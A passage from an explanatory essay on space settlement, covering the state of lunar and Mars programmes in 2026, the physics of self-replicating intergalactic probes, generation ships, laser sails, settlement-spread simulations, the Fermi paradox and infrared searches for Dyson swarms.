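Advocates reasonably answer the advice to wait by saying that a base with regular deliveries doesn't have to be independent and can run the experiments the Weinersmiths ask for. Robert Zubrin, who founded the Mars Society, has argued since *The Case for Mars* (1996) that crews should start small and make fuel and other supplies from local materials. He finds the cancer risk of a return trip smaller than ordinary risks such as smoking. On this view, people would learn to live on Mars by living there, as they did in other hard places.

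The reply is a much stronger argument for bases staffed by adult volunteers than for settlement by families. Settlers in the Arctic had air, full gravity and a long record of healthy births, and Zubrin's comparison covers a trip of only a few years, which is much shorter than a childhood. Studies of animals in orbiting centrifuges could resolve much of the question about low gravity before any family moved, and both sides have reason to want them.

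The value of a settlement as a refuge depends partly on how soon it can survive without Earth. In Turyshev's example, there is a 1 percent chance that a disaster kills everyone on Earth within a century. If an independent settlement takes 30 years to build and then has a 90 percent chance of surviving such a disaster, it cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.63 percentage points. A settlement that still needed medicines or electronics from Earth would reduce the risk much less. Spending the same money on preventing the disaster might also achieve more.

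### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 on NASA's Artemis II mission. In 2027, the Artemis III crew will stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with test versions of landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to NASA. The first landing should follow in 2028, with two astronauts spending about a week on the surface. NASA has not yet chosen which lander to use and will base its choice on the test results, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*.

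NASA also plans a base near the Moon's south pole. Its *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026) sets out three phases with 73 landings and about 214 tonnes of cargo, ending with crews living there continuously. Astronomy's *NASA's $30B plan to build a Moon base* dates the last phase to 2036. At Turyshev's 30 tonnes per person, that cargo would equip seven residents. For Mars, NASA plans to scout landing sites with robotic helicopters and to test nuclear-electric propulsion.

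China aims to land people on the Moon by 2030. Two Long March-10 rockets will launch the lander and the crew separately, and two of the three astronauts will land, as Fan and Li (2026) report in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*. As of November 2026, the full rocket had not yet made a test flight, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). China's next planned Mars trip is a robotic mission to bring back samples.

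SpaceX has by far the most ambitious schedule. In July 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, a figure he himself called outrageous, as Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*. He also expects people on Mars within five years and thousands there within 10 to 12, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*. But before it sold shares to the public, SpaceX warned investors that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never make money, as Reuters reported in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

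If each person on the Moon needs 30 tonnes of equipment, a settlement of 10,000 would need 300,000 tonnes, about 1,400 times what NASA plans to land by 2036. Turyshev considers a first crewed trip to Mars between 2036 and 2046 possible but unlikely to go as planned. If funding lasts, he expects habitats that can recover from breakdowns, as well as trials of local production, within 10 to 20 years. He gives no date for an independent population.

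### Machines and altered descendants

The findings on bones, pregnancy and inbreeding apply only to biological people much like those alive today. A robot or a digital mind would need no air, food or gravity, but it would still need spare parts, so the equipment balance applies to machines in full. Engineers would have to test chips separately for radiation damage, because a dose that is safe for a person can still flip a bit or burn out a circuit.

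Gene editing could also make our descendants biologically different from us, adapting them to low gravity or high radiation. No experiment has shown that such changes would work in people, and Turyshev leaves them out of his calculations as speculative. If pregnancy at Martian gravity turned out to be unsafe, people could have children only in rotating habitats or on Earth, but machines could still spread as far as their fuel and spare parts allowed.

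## Designs for reaching other stars and galaxies

A machine that could travel to another star, stop there and copy itself would avoid most of the limits the human body places on expansion. Nobody knows how to build one. To test whether one is possible, researchers use exploratory engineering, a method that comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler. They sketch a design that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build, then check whether its masses, speeds and energies are consistent.

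A sound design of this kind shows that no known physical law forbids the task, but not when the machine will be built or how likely anyone is to build it. It also doesn't show that steps nobody has calculated are possible, and a probe that can't brake is useless for settlement. A flaw in one step matters less if another method could replace that step.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) ask whether a civilisation around a single star could send a probe to every galaxy within reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can do, so they expect self-copying machines and artificial intelligence within a few thousand years. In their plan, a Dyson swarm around the Sun powers fixed launchers that fire replicating probes. These small craft build copies of themselves and other machinery from local material.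 Each probe coasts to its galaxy, brakes with a rocket, lands on a planet or asteroid and builds a new swarm, which launches probes to that galaxy's stars.

### A 30-gram payload

The replicator is the part that has to arrive in working order. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit for its mass is 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself. For a lower limit, they look to living things. A bacterium weighs less than a trillionth of a gram, and the smallest acorns weigh a gram and grow into trees that make more acorns. They settle on 30 grams, including manipulator arms and an AI. Data storage is not an obstacle, because all the world's data, as estimated in 2011, would fit into 3 grams at the density of DNA.

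The acorn comparison makes the replicator's task look easier than it is. An acorn grows in soil, air and liquid water and makes wood, whereas the replicator would have to start on bare rock in a vacuum and make computers, launchers and rocket fuel. Even the optimistic plan for a self-expanding factory on the Moon begins with nearly 8 tonnes of machines. In *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, a 2018 talk, Armstrong says that many people find the 30-gram figure ridiculous, though it isn't clear whether they think it is too heavy or too light.

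The plan can tolerate a large error in the replicator's estimated mass, because launch mass and energy grow only in proportion to the payload. If the replicator weighed 30 kilograms, the most energy-intensive version of the plan would need the Sun's output for eight months instead of six hours. If it weighed 500 tonnes, that version would need the Sun's output for 11,400 years.

### Braking from near light speed

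A launcher stays at home, so the probe doesn't have to carry fuel for speeding up. It does have to carry fuel for slowing down. At speeds close to that of light, the rocket equation becomes

delta-v = c tanh((u / c) ln(M₀ / M₁))

where *u* is the exhaust speed and M₀ and M₁ are again the masses before and after the burn. For small numbers tanh(*x*) is almost equal to *x*, which gives back the ordinary rocket equation. For large ones it approaches 1, so no amount of fuel takes a rocket past light speed. If the engine turns a share η of its fuel's mass into energy, the exhaust speed is at best

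u / c = √(2η − η²)

Solving for the mass ratio, with β for delta-v as a fraction of light speed, gives

M₀ / M₁ = ((1 + β) / (1 − β))^(c / 2u)

A fission rocket has an exhaust speed of about 4 percent of light speed. To stop from half of light speed, its mass with fuel must be about a million times its mass without fuel, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg run the same calculation for three engines and three speeds.

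| Engine | Fuel mass turned into energy | Exhaust speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass to stop from 50% of light speed | From 80% | From 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 17.6% | 57% | 79 g | 208 g | 3.2 kg |
| Fusion | 0.36% | 8.4% | 20 kg | 13.6 tonnes | 1.3 billion tonnes |
| Fission | 0.08% | 4.0% | 31 tonnes | 32 million tonnes | more than Jupiter |

Each engine is assigned one workable speed, and the masses are rounded up. A fourth design has no main rocket and relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works only for trips to the most distant galaxies.

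| Design | Launch mass | Launch speed | Greatest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

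These probes coast, so they can't reach as far as craft that hold a steady speed, and the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the distance. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's.

The "six hours" in the paper's title is how long the swarm would take to collect enough energy to launch the fleet of fusion probes, assuming that it turns a third of the sunlight into power and the launchers pass half of that on to the probes. The launches themselves would have to take longer, since sending 1.5 billion probes in six hours would mean launching 70,000 a second. Launching a single fission probe would use as much energy as the whole world now uses in a year and a half.

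### How much depends on the engine

An error in exhaust speed matters much more than an error in payload, because it changes the exponent in the rocket equation. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg says that halving the efficiency squares the ratio of launch mass to payload. This is true if "efficiency" means exhaust speed, and halving that speed would raise the fission probe's launch mass from 31 tonnes to about 32 million tonnes.

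Losing half the energy does less harm, because exhaust speed depends on the square root of the energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fission rocket burns 90 percent of its uranium, and say that current reactor designs could burn a little over 50 percent. At 50 percent, the launch mass would be 3,400 tonnes and the fleet would need two days of the Sun's output instead of half an hour. That increase doesn't rule out the plan, but the last part of the burn is a separate problem. A chain reaction in uranium-235 needs several hundred grams of it even in the best arrangement, so an ordinary reactor would stop long before the craft had shrunk to 30 grams. If the engine had to stop at 1 kilogram, the launch mass would be about 1,000 tonnes even with 90 percent of the uranium burnt.

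The fuel also has to last the journey. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years. A probe launched at half the speed of light would take more than 2 billion years to travel a billion light years, and would arrive with only about a seventh of its uranium-235. Thorium lasts far longer, but the probe would have to convert it into fissile uranium before braking. The fusion design uses deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of only 12 years. Using deuterium and helium-3 instead would solve that problem because both are stable, and would also yield slightly more energy per kilogram. Neither substitution breaks a law of physics, but the fission design as published would work only for fairly near galaxies.

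Other ways of braking would avoid the rocket equation. A magnetic sail is a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas in and around a galaxy. Sandberg cites a calculation that such a sail could slow a probe from 99 percent of light speed to interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. Armstrong describes another method, due to Drexler, in which the craft splits in two. The front part flies on and shines a laser back at the payload, which slows down without carrying the laser's fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg left magnetic sails out to be conservative, so their fuel estimates are much too high if such a sail works.

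### Dust on the way

At 99 percent of light speed, a dust grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe could survive anything smaller, and make up for the losses by sending spares. For one probe to arrive on average, the number they must launch is

R = e^(dAρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the area of the probe's front and ρ the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. With a front of one square centimetre, a probe bound for the farthest galaxies would meet 3.4 dangerous grains on average, and one in 31 would get through. They send 40.

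Sending 40 probes to each of the farthest galaxies isn't quite enough, because each galaxy would still have about a 27 percent chance of receiving none. Raising the chance that at least one arrives to 99 percent would take about 140 probes per galaxy, which a civilisation with a Dyson swarm could easily launch. Nearer galaxies need far fewer.

The narrow front is less plausible, because a 35-tonne probe made mostly of uranium, with a front of one square centimetre, would be a rod 18 kilometres long. Widening the front to 100 square centimetres would shorten the rod to 180 metres, but by the same formula only about one in 150 probes would survive to the limit of their range. The formula probably underestimates the survival rate of such heavy probes, because a blast that destroys a small probe might only dent a large one.

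Armstrong and Sandberg write that ten times as much coarse dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group, but their formula implies a less severe limit. Sandberg later estimated the range of a single probe at 1,194 megaparsecs, or 3.9 billion light years. Ten times the dust would cut this to 390 million light years, which is still far beyond the Local Group and the Virgo cluster.

Dust inside galaxies is a bigger obstacle. It can be a few million times denser than the dust between them, which limits an unshielded probe at 99 percent of light speed to a few thousand light years at most. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, suggest a speed limit that works out to 64 percent of light speed inside a galaxy, above which collisions with hydrogen begin to create new particles. Slower craft might therefore have to build bases outside the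 Milky Way's dusty disc for the fast probes to start from. Spending a few thousand years on this would make no difference to what the probes could reach.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg would power the launch by turning Mercury into mirrors. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface, which power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space. Factories there turn the rock into more collectors, which beam energy back to the digging machines.

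They assume that collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that new collectors take five years to come into use. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so in five years a square metre of collector lifts enough material for nearly 700 more square metres. Six such rounds are enough to enclose the Sun. In their simulation, the planet is used up in 31 years, with most of the mass going in the last four. If each round produced a tenth as much, about nine would be needed instead of six. Armstrong therefore says that the details hardly matter once collectors are powering the production of more collectors.

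Heat would probably slow the work of dismantling Mercury, although the paper mentions it only as a concern about cooling the core. Lifting all of the planet's mass takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and nine times as much energy goes into processing or is lost. If most of that became heat on the planet within four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even if processing moved into orbit and the launchers wasted only a tenth as much energy as they put into lifting, keeping the surface below 1,000 K would stretch the job to over a thousand years.

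A thinner swarm avoids most of the problem. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely mirror is a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame, and enough film to surround the Sun would have about 0.1 percent of Mercury's mass. The 31-year figure is therefore fragile, but building a swarm within a few thousand years is consistent with the physics. Nobody has yet demonstrated the loop, in which a factory in space makes all its own parts faster than they wear out.

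### Parts that must work after billions of years

Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a probe able to lie dormant on the way to another star could probably do so on the way to another galaxy. This is the weakest inference in the plan, because damage that is harmless over a century builds up over a longer flight. The longest-lived spacecraft have run for about half a century, and an intergalactic flight would last tens of millions of times longer.

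According to *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018), gas striking a gram-sized probe at such speeds would ruin unshielded electronics within hours. A shield that lasted for years might weigh hundreds of grams or more, many times as much as the 30-gram replicator. Gas between galaxies is roughly a million times thinner than gas near the Sun, but a trip of 4 billion light years is about a billion times as long as one to Proxima Centauri, so the probe would hit about a thousand times as many atoms. In the heavier designs, the braking fuel could serve as a shield. The 5-kilogram antimatter probe has little material to shield it, and its antimatter must never touch the walls of its container.

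A probe would also have to correct its course on the way, because astronomers see a distant galaxy as it was billions of years ago and the probe would arrive billions of years from now. It would need a telescope to observe what lies ahead, a power source, and a way to make spare parts during the flight.

All this could make each probe much heavier, but the Sun could still supply enough energy to launch the fleet. Suppose a civilisation launches a trillion 50-tonne probes at 90 percent of light speed, each made mostly of shielding and braking with a magnetic sail. By Armstrong and Sandberg's count, that is hundreds of probes for each reachable galaxy. With the efficiencies they assume, the launch would use the Sun's whole output for 2.9 years, or 0.1 percent of it for about 3,000 years. Energy is the most secure part of the argument, because the estimate could be too low by a factor of many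 thousands and the launch would still be feasible. However, extra energy can't help if every probe fails in the same way after a billion years.

### Moving people instead

People are far heavier cargo than replicators. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, estimates the energy needed to move ten billion people to another star at a tenth of light speed. At 1,000 tonnes of ship per person, the total mass is 10¹³ tonnes. Accelerating and then decelerating it would take about 10³¹ joules, equal to seven hours of the Sun's output or some 16 billion years of human energy use at the present rate.

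Moving one person would therefore take 10²¹ joules, about the same as launching a fission probe that could settle a whole galaxy. This estimate includes only the ships' kinetic energy. If the ships carried fusion rockets with the exhaust speed Armstrong and Sandberg assume, they would set out with nearly ten times their own mass in fuel and use about three times as much energy.

Harry recommends staying on Earth and keeping it habitable after the Sun has changed. A sunshade would block the light of the swollen Sun. Fusion reactors floating in the atmospheres of the giant planets would power an artificial sun, and satellites would relay its light to imitate day, night and the seasons. To move Earth clear of the red giant, machines would fire a stream of oxygen from Jupiter past Earth for 100 million years, and the stream's gravity would pull Earth into an orbit 20 percent wider. Sinking 8.2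 tonnes of antimatter to the edge of Earth's core each year would replace the heat that moves the continents. The hydrogen and helium in the giant planets could provide enough fuel to light Earth for 9.1 quadrillion years, nearly 2 million times its present age.

Over 10 billion years the artificial sun would use about 5,400 times as much energy as the migration. Harry prefers it because it needs much less power at any moment, whereas a ship accelerating at 1 g has to use its energy within weeks. But this is a weak reason to stay, because the migrants need not all leave together. With the same power as the artificial sun, ten billion people could leave in batches over less than 2 million years, and Earth will not become too hot for a billion years or more.

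Harry puts the oxygen stream at 120,000 tonnes a second, but the mass and duration in the paper imply about ten times that. The reactors would have to fuse ordinary helium, which is much harder than fusing deuterium and tritium. A sunshade failure during the red giant phase could kill everything on Earth's surface within hours.

A stronger reason to stay is that repair crews and raw materials would be nearby, while a ship between stars has only what it carries. Harry ranks the safeguards as ten times easier than living in space habitats and a hundred times easier than migration, but gives no calculation for either number. Harry also mentions the compromise of sending embryos or genetic code and raising the settlers on arrival, which would spread humanity while leaving nearly everyone now alive at home.

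### Slower routes

A generation ship is one whose passengers live and die on board, so only their descendants arrive. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) describes the usual designs as having hundreds of square kilometres of living space and thousands to hundreds of thousands of people.

With Harry's 1,000 tonnes per person, a ship for 10,000 people travelling at 1 percent of light speed would need 9 × 10²² joules to start and stop, or about 140 years of present world energy use. At 10 percent, it would need 100 times as much. The voyage to Proxima Centauri would take 420 years at the lower speed. Supplying each passenger with 10 kilowatts throughout would take only about one seventy-thousandth as much energy as moving the ship, whereas on slow trips between planets, supplying the passengers takes more energy than moving the ship. The harder requirement is a sealed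 habitat that works for four centuries without deliveries. The longest test so far lasted two years.

A chain of settlements would avoid the need for a single long voyage. Icy bodies orbit far beyond Neptune, and others probably drift between the stars. Centauri Dreams describes a plan in which people travel to an icy body at a thousandth of light speed, covering about 400 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. They settle there for 50 years, then build another ship and move on. They would reach Proxima Centauri after 664 hops and 38,000 years.

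The stops take up nearly nine tenths of that time, so faster ships would hardly help. At the same pace, a chain of settlements could cross the Milky Way in about 900 million years if there were suitable bodies all the way. It could not leave the galaxy, because its ships would travel at a thousandth of light speed, which is only half of escape speed. Each settlement would need fusion power to live without sunlight and would have to find metals in a body made largely of ice. Readers of the site doubted that hundreds of successive societies would keep to one plan, but this matters less if each group moves on for its own reasons. They also expected somebody with better ships to overtake the settlers, which would make the spread faster.

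A robotic craft that doesn't need to stop can be slower still. A private group hopes to launch the Fermi Explorer in about 2029 for under $15 million and expects it to reach Alpha Centauri in roughly 80,000 years, according to TechSpot's *This tiny space mission wants to reach Alpha Centauri* (2026).

### Laser sails today

The fastest design that engineers have begun to test is the laser sail, a thin mirror that a beam of light pushes. Light carries momentum, so a perfect mirror reflecting a beam of power *P* feels a force of 2*P*/*c*. A beam of 100 gigawatts, the output of about a hundred large power stations, exerts only 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. That force accelerates a 2-gram craft at about 34,000 times Earth's gravity.

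Breakthrough Starshot, which Yuri Milner announced in 2016, planned to use such a beam for about ten minutes to bring a gram-sized craft to 20 percent of light speed. The craft would fly past Alpha Centauri about 20 years later. Milner pledged $100 million, but the project spent far less and is now on hold, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. James Benford, who led the sail team for several years, objects to that account in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026). He says the project paused in 2024 after meeting its aim of looking for fatal flaws and finding credible solutions to the main problems. His view of the technology is closer to Scientific American's than the titles suggest, since he says the solutions exist mostly as concepts and still need experiments.

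The laser is the part furthest from ready. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, also from 2026, Benford describes an array of 100 million small lasers and estimates that its size and power are about five orders of magnitude beyond anything that exists. Laboratories have locked tens of lasers together. Benford thinks prices must fall a hundredfold to a thousandfold for the whole system to cost about 10 billion dollars. An engineer quoted in Scientific American puts today's price at 100 dollars a watt and the target at 1 to 5 cents, which would require at least a 2,000-fold fall.

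Sails have advanced further. *Pentagonal Photonic Crystal Mirrors* (2024) reports a patterned silicon nitride mirror 60 millimetres square and 200 nanometres thick, with nearly 30,000 times the area of the largest in 2016. Starshot's sail would have more than 5,000 times that area and would have to weigh about a fifth as much per square metre. *Direct Radiation Pressure Measurements for Lightsail Membranes* (2024) reports a measurement of a laser's push on a membrane 50 nanometres thick. The light was about 5,000 times weaker than Starshot's beam would be, and it moved the membrane by tens of picometres, less than the width of an atom.

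A sail that drifts off the beam is lost within milliseconds, and the beam can't follow it from so far away, so the sail has to steer itself back. Lin, van Ravenstein and colleagues (2026) find in *Asymptotic stability of laser-driven lightsails* that tiny gratings on a flat sail could do this, and that relativistic effects could damp the wobbling that follows. Their model is two-dimensional and treats the sail as rigid, whereas a real one would bend. Engineers at Texas A&M University have used a laser to move devices narrower than a hair in all three dimensions (Tangermann 2026, *Scientists Say They’ve Figured Out a Way to Get to Alpha Centauri*). Students at Cornell University have released free-flying sails in orbit (Williams 2026, *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*), but nobody has yet driven a spacecraft with a laser.

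Sending data home may be harder than reaching another star. Starshot aimed to return 100 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, and Benford says this could take decades. A heavier craft could carry a better transmitter. In a system designed for the lowest cost, speed falls only as the fourth root of mass, so a 30-gram craft, as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator, would fly at about half the speed of a 2-gram one and would still have no way to stop.

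## What settlement simulations and searches for other civilisations add

If each settlement launches its own ships, the settled region's growth rate depends on more than ship speed. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) simulate the spread of settlements from five inputs: the ships' speed, their range, the wait before a new settlement can launch a ship, the share of star systems suitable for settlement, and the motion of the stars. They then add a sixth, how long each settlement lasts.

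### How a settlement front moves

In the simulation, each settled system sends a ship to the unsettled system it can reach soonest, and launches again once it has built another ship. When there are plenty of targets, the effective length of a hop, *h*, is about two thirds of the ship's range. If ships travel at speed *v* and the wait between launches is *T*, the edge of the settled region advances at about

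front speed = h / (h/v + T)

With a range of 10 light years, a speed of 1 percent of light speed and a wait of 100 years between flights, each flight takes 667 years and the settlement front would cross the Milky Way in about 11 million years. But some settlements at the edge have no unsettled system ahead of them within range. The full formula includes the resulting delays and gives about 28 million years.

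Most earlier simulations kept the stars fixed, which allows settlement to stall. In these simulations, it spreads freely only if a typical system has about four suitable neighbours within range. Near the Sun, this requires a range of 7 light years if every system is suitable and 16 light years if one in ten is. But real stars drift past each other at about 30 kilometres a second, which brings new targets into range, and the fastest stars carry their settlements along at around 100 kilometres a second. Even with very slow ships, that motion alone would spread settlements across the galaxy within 300 million years, a small fraction of the Milky Way's age of more than 10 billion years.

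In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan reached a different answer. They assumed that only crowded worlds send out ships and that long-lived civilisations grow slowly, so filling the galaxy could take longer than the galaxy has existed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat the objections that crowding is an unlikely motive, because emigration between stars could hardly relieve it, and that the argument requires every settlement to show the same restraint for ever.

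### When a galaxy stays partly empty

A galaxy that settlers have crossed may not stay settled. Suppose a settlement lasts *L* years on average before it dies out or stops launching ships, and can found a new one every *W* years while empty systems remain. The settled share of suitable systems, *X*, then changes at the rate

dX/dt = X(1 − X)/W − X/L

and levels off at X = 1 − W/L. If settlements last a million years, a launch interval of 10,000 years keeps 99 percent of suitable systems settled. An interval of 500,000 years keeps half of them settled, and one of 900,000 years a tenth. At a million years or more, the settlers die out.

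The launch interval can be much longer than the time needed to build a ship, because it includes waiting for a suitable star to drift into range. Even so, a mostly empty galaxy that still has settlers needs *W* and *L* to be nearly equal, which would be a coincidence. The simulations weaken this objection because, where suitable systems lie close together, settlers from one system keep resettling others after each collapse, while large regions around the cluster stay empty. In one run with such clusters, a system had an 89 percent chance of going at least a million years without settlers.

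In another example, with 3 percent of systems suitable and settlements that last a million years, Earth has about a 10 percent chance of having had no settlers for a million years. That is a short time in Earth's history, and by the simple formula the chance falls exponentially, to one in 10 billion for 10 million years. But a short settlement in the distant past might have left no trace that geologists could recognise, so nobody knows how long an absence of settlers the model has to explain.

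Simulations like these show which inputs matter, though they can't establish whether other civilisations exist. Ship speed greatly changes the time needed to cross the galaxy, but every plausible crossing time is short compared with the galaxy's age. The ratio of launch interval to settlement lifetime matters much more, because it determines whether the galaxy ends up full, patchy or empty.

### Reading the silence

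The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if other technological civilisations existed in our galaxy, some would have reached Earth by now. This holds only if civilisations are common, expansion is feasible, some of them attempt it, their settlements last, and we would notice them. If we see nobody, at least one of these conditions is false.

Civilisations may be rare, or expansion may be harder than the probe designs suggest, since nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw rock. Crewed ships would also need a lot of energy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate that sending 10,000 people at 5 percent of light speed would take about as much energy as a civilisation of 900 billion people produces in six years.

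Expanding civilisations may also end early, or be hard to see. Radio searches have covered very little, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues repeat a comparison with looking for dolphins in a small pool's worth of the ocean. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that conspicuous species may attract attackers and die out, or that species may hide for fear of this. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines could spread without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy. A civilisation could also be dormant, waiting for a colder universe. Explanations based on motives share the weakness that a single group that behaved differently could fill the galaxy.

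The silence cannot decide between these explanations, because an observation favours one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first:

odds after = odds before × (chance of silence under A / chance of silence under B)

Each explanation makes silence likely, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and observing silence barely changes the odds. But the explanations have very different consequences for people. If civilisations are rare, the reachable galaxies may be empty. If expansion is hard or settlements collapse, our own expansion would probably face the same problem. If other civilisations are hidden, they may already occupy some of those galaxies. Observations can help where the explanations make different predictions, and the most direct test is to look for waste heat.

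### Searches for Dyson swarms

A Dyson swarm has to give off the energy it collects, mostly as infrared light. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years and announced seven candidates, all small red stars. Each seemed to give off between 7 and 17 percent of its light as unexplained infrared.

The infrared data came from WISE, a survey telescope that blurs together objects less than 6 to 12 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A distant, dusty galaxy behind a star could therefore look like heat from the star. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues checked two candidates with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope (*Project Hephaistos*, 2026). Ren, Garrett and colleagues checked the others against older images and radio surveys (*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project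 Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, 2026).

| Candidate | Result of follow-up |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb shows a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star, which accounts for the infrared |
| G | The infrared comes mainly from an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away |
| B and C | Strong evidence of a background source |
| A | Suggestive evidence, from a nearby radio source |
| F | No obvious sign of a background source |

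The archive method found no problem with candidate F, but this means little because it didn't clearly reveal the problem with D either. Three candidates added later, H, I and J, are also unresolved, and H and J show marginal signs of contamination.

The 2024 team expected only two or three such overlaps because they applied the odds of an overlap only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added its light. The same odds applied to all 5 million stars give about 60 overlaps, though other tests would have removed many of them. Faint dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates, but nobody has yet counted how many are bright enough to do so.

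### Searches for whole galaxies

A civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would make the galaxy glow in the infrared. In 2015, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* reported that no galaxy resolved in its survey had more than 85 percent of its starlight turned into waste heat. That limit was loose because dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared.

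Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used 19,617 galaxies to derive a tighter limit. They conclude that at most 0.016 percent of nearby galaxies turn an amount of starlight equal to a fifth or more of the Milky Way's into heat at around room temperature. Such limits follow from a statistical rule. If a search could have detected a signal in any of *N* galaxies but found none, then with 95 percent confidence at most 3/*N* of galaxies have one.

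But Huang and colleagues had removed galaxies whose colours suggested intense star formation or an active black hole, and a galaxy full of Dyson swarms could have similar colours. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* makes this criticism in its August 2026 instalment and uses a slower method, modelling each galaxy's stars, dust and black hole together at 24 wavelengths. In quiet galaxies, this can detect swarms that capture only 4 or 5 percent of the starlight. None of the 129 galaxies tested showed any, so fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their light. This limit is higher than Huang and colleagues' because the sample is far smaller.

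Both results are evidence against galaxies fully enclosed in collectors, but only weak evidence against settled galaxies in general. If each of a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way had a civilisation using as much power as the sunlight that strikes Earth, together they would use 2 × 10²⁸ watts. That is about half a billionth of the galaxy's starlight, too little for either search to detect.

### How neighbours would limit us

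Other expanding civilisations could take galaxies that cosmic expansion would otherwise leave within our reach. Olson models them with two numbers, their common speed and how often new ones appear in a given volume. We can see such a civilisation only between the arrival of its light and the arrival of its ships. In the time that light covers a distance *R*, ships at a fraction *v* of light speed cover *vR*. Of all the civilisations near enough for their light to have reached us, the share whose ships have not is therefore

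1 − v³

a factor that recurs in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). It is 88 percent at half of light speed, 27 percent at 90 percent and 3 percent at 99 percent. Olson's simplified model, in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), shows that we could see nobody even if a substantial part of the universe were already occupied.

Olson (2016) works out the lasting consequences of a sighting in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*. He assumes that both civilisations expand at the same speed, that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that we set out as soon as we see the others begin. The final boundary lies closer to us than to them because they were expanding while their light travelled to us. The table applies his formula to a civilisation first seen 3 billion light years away,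 with Ord's 20 billion galaxies as the total.

| Speed of both civilisations | Galaxies we could reach alone (billion) | Galaxies left to us (billion) | Share we keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 0.02 | 0.019 | 97% |
| 25% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 62% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.88 | 35% |
| 75% | 8.4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 90% | 15 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 99% | 19 | 0.12 | 0.6% |

The losses are already large at half of light speed. The number of galaxies left to us peaks at three quarters of light speed. If faster travel is possible, we lose more galaxies to the others' head start than we gain from our own extra speed. Their distance matters little. A civilisation seen 8 billion light years away would leave us at most about twice as many galaxies as one seen nearby, because it has had longer to grow since its light set out.

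If we saw two civilisations, we could face a boundary in every direction. With both 3 billion light years away, this would happen at expansion speeds above 76 percent of light speed if they were 90 degrees apart in the sky, and above 29 percent if they were on opposite sides of us.

Olson calls these best cases, since we might see the others at a later stage or run into some we had not seen. The worst sightings are also the least likely, because the fastest civilisations are visible only briefly. The assumption that no one shares or fights simplifies the geometry, but there is no evidence for it.

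### An estimate of when we would meet others

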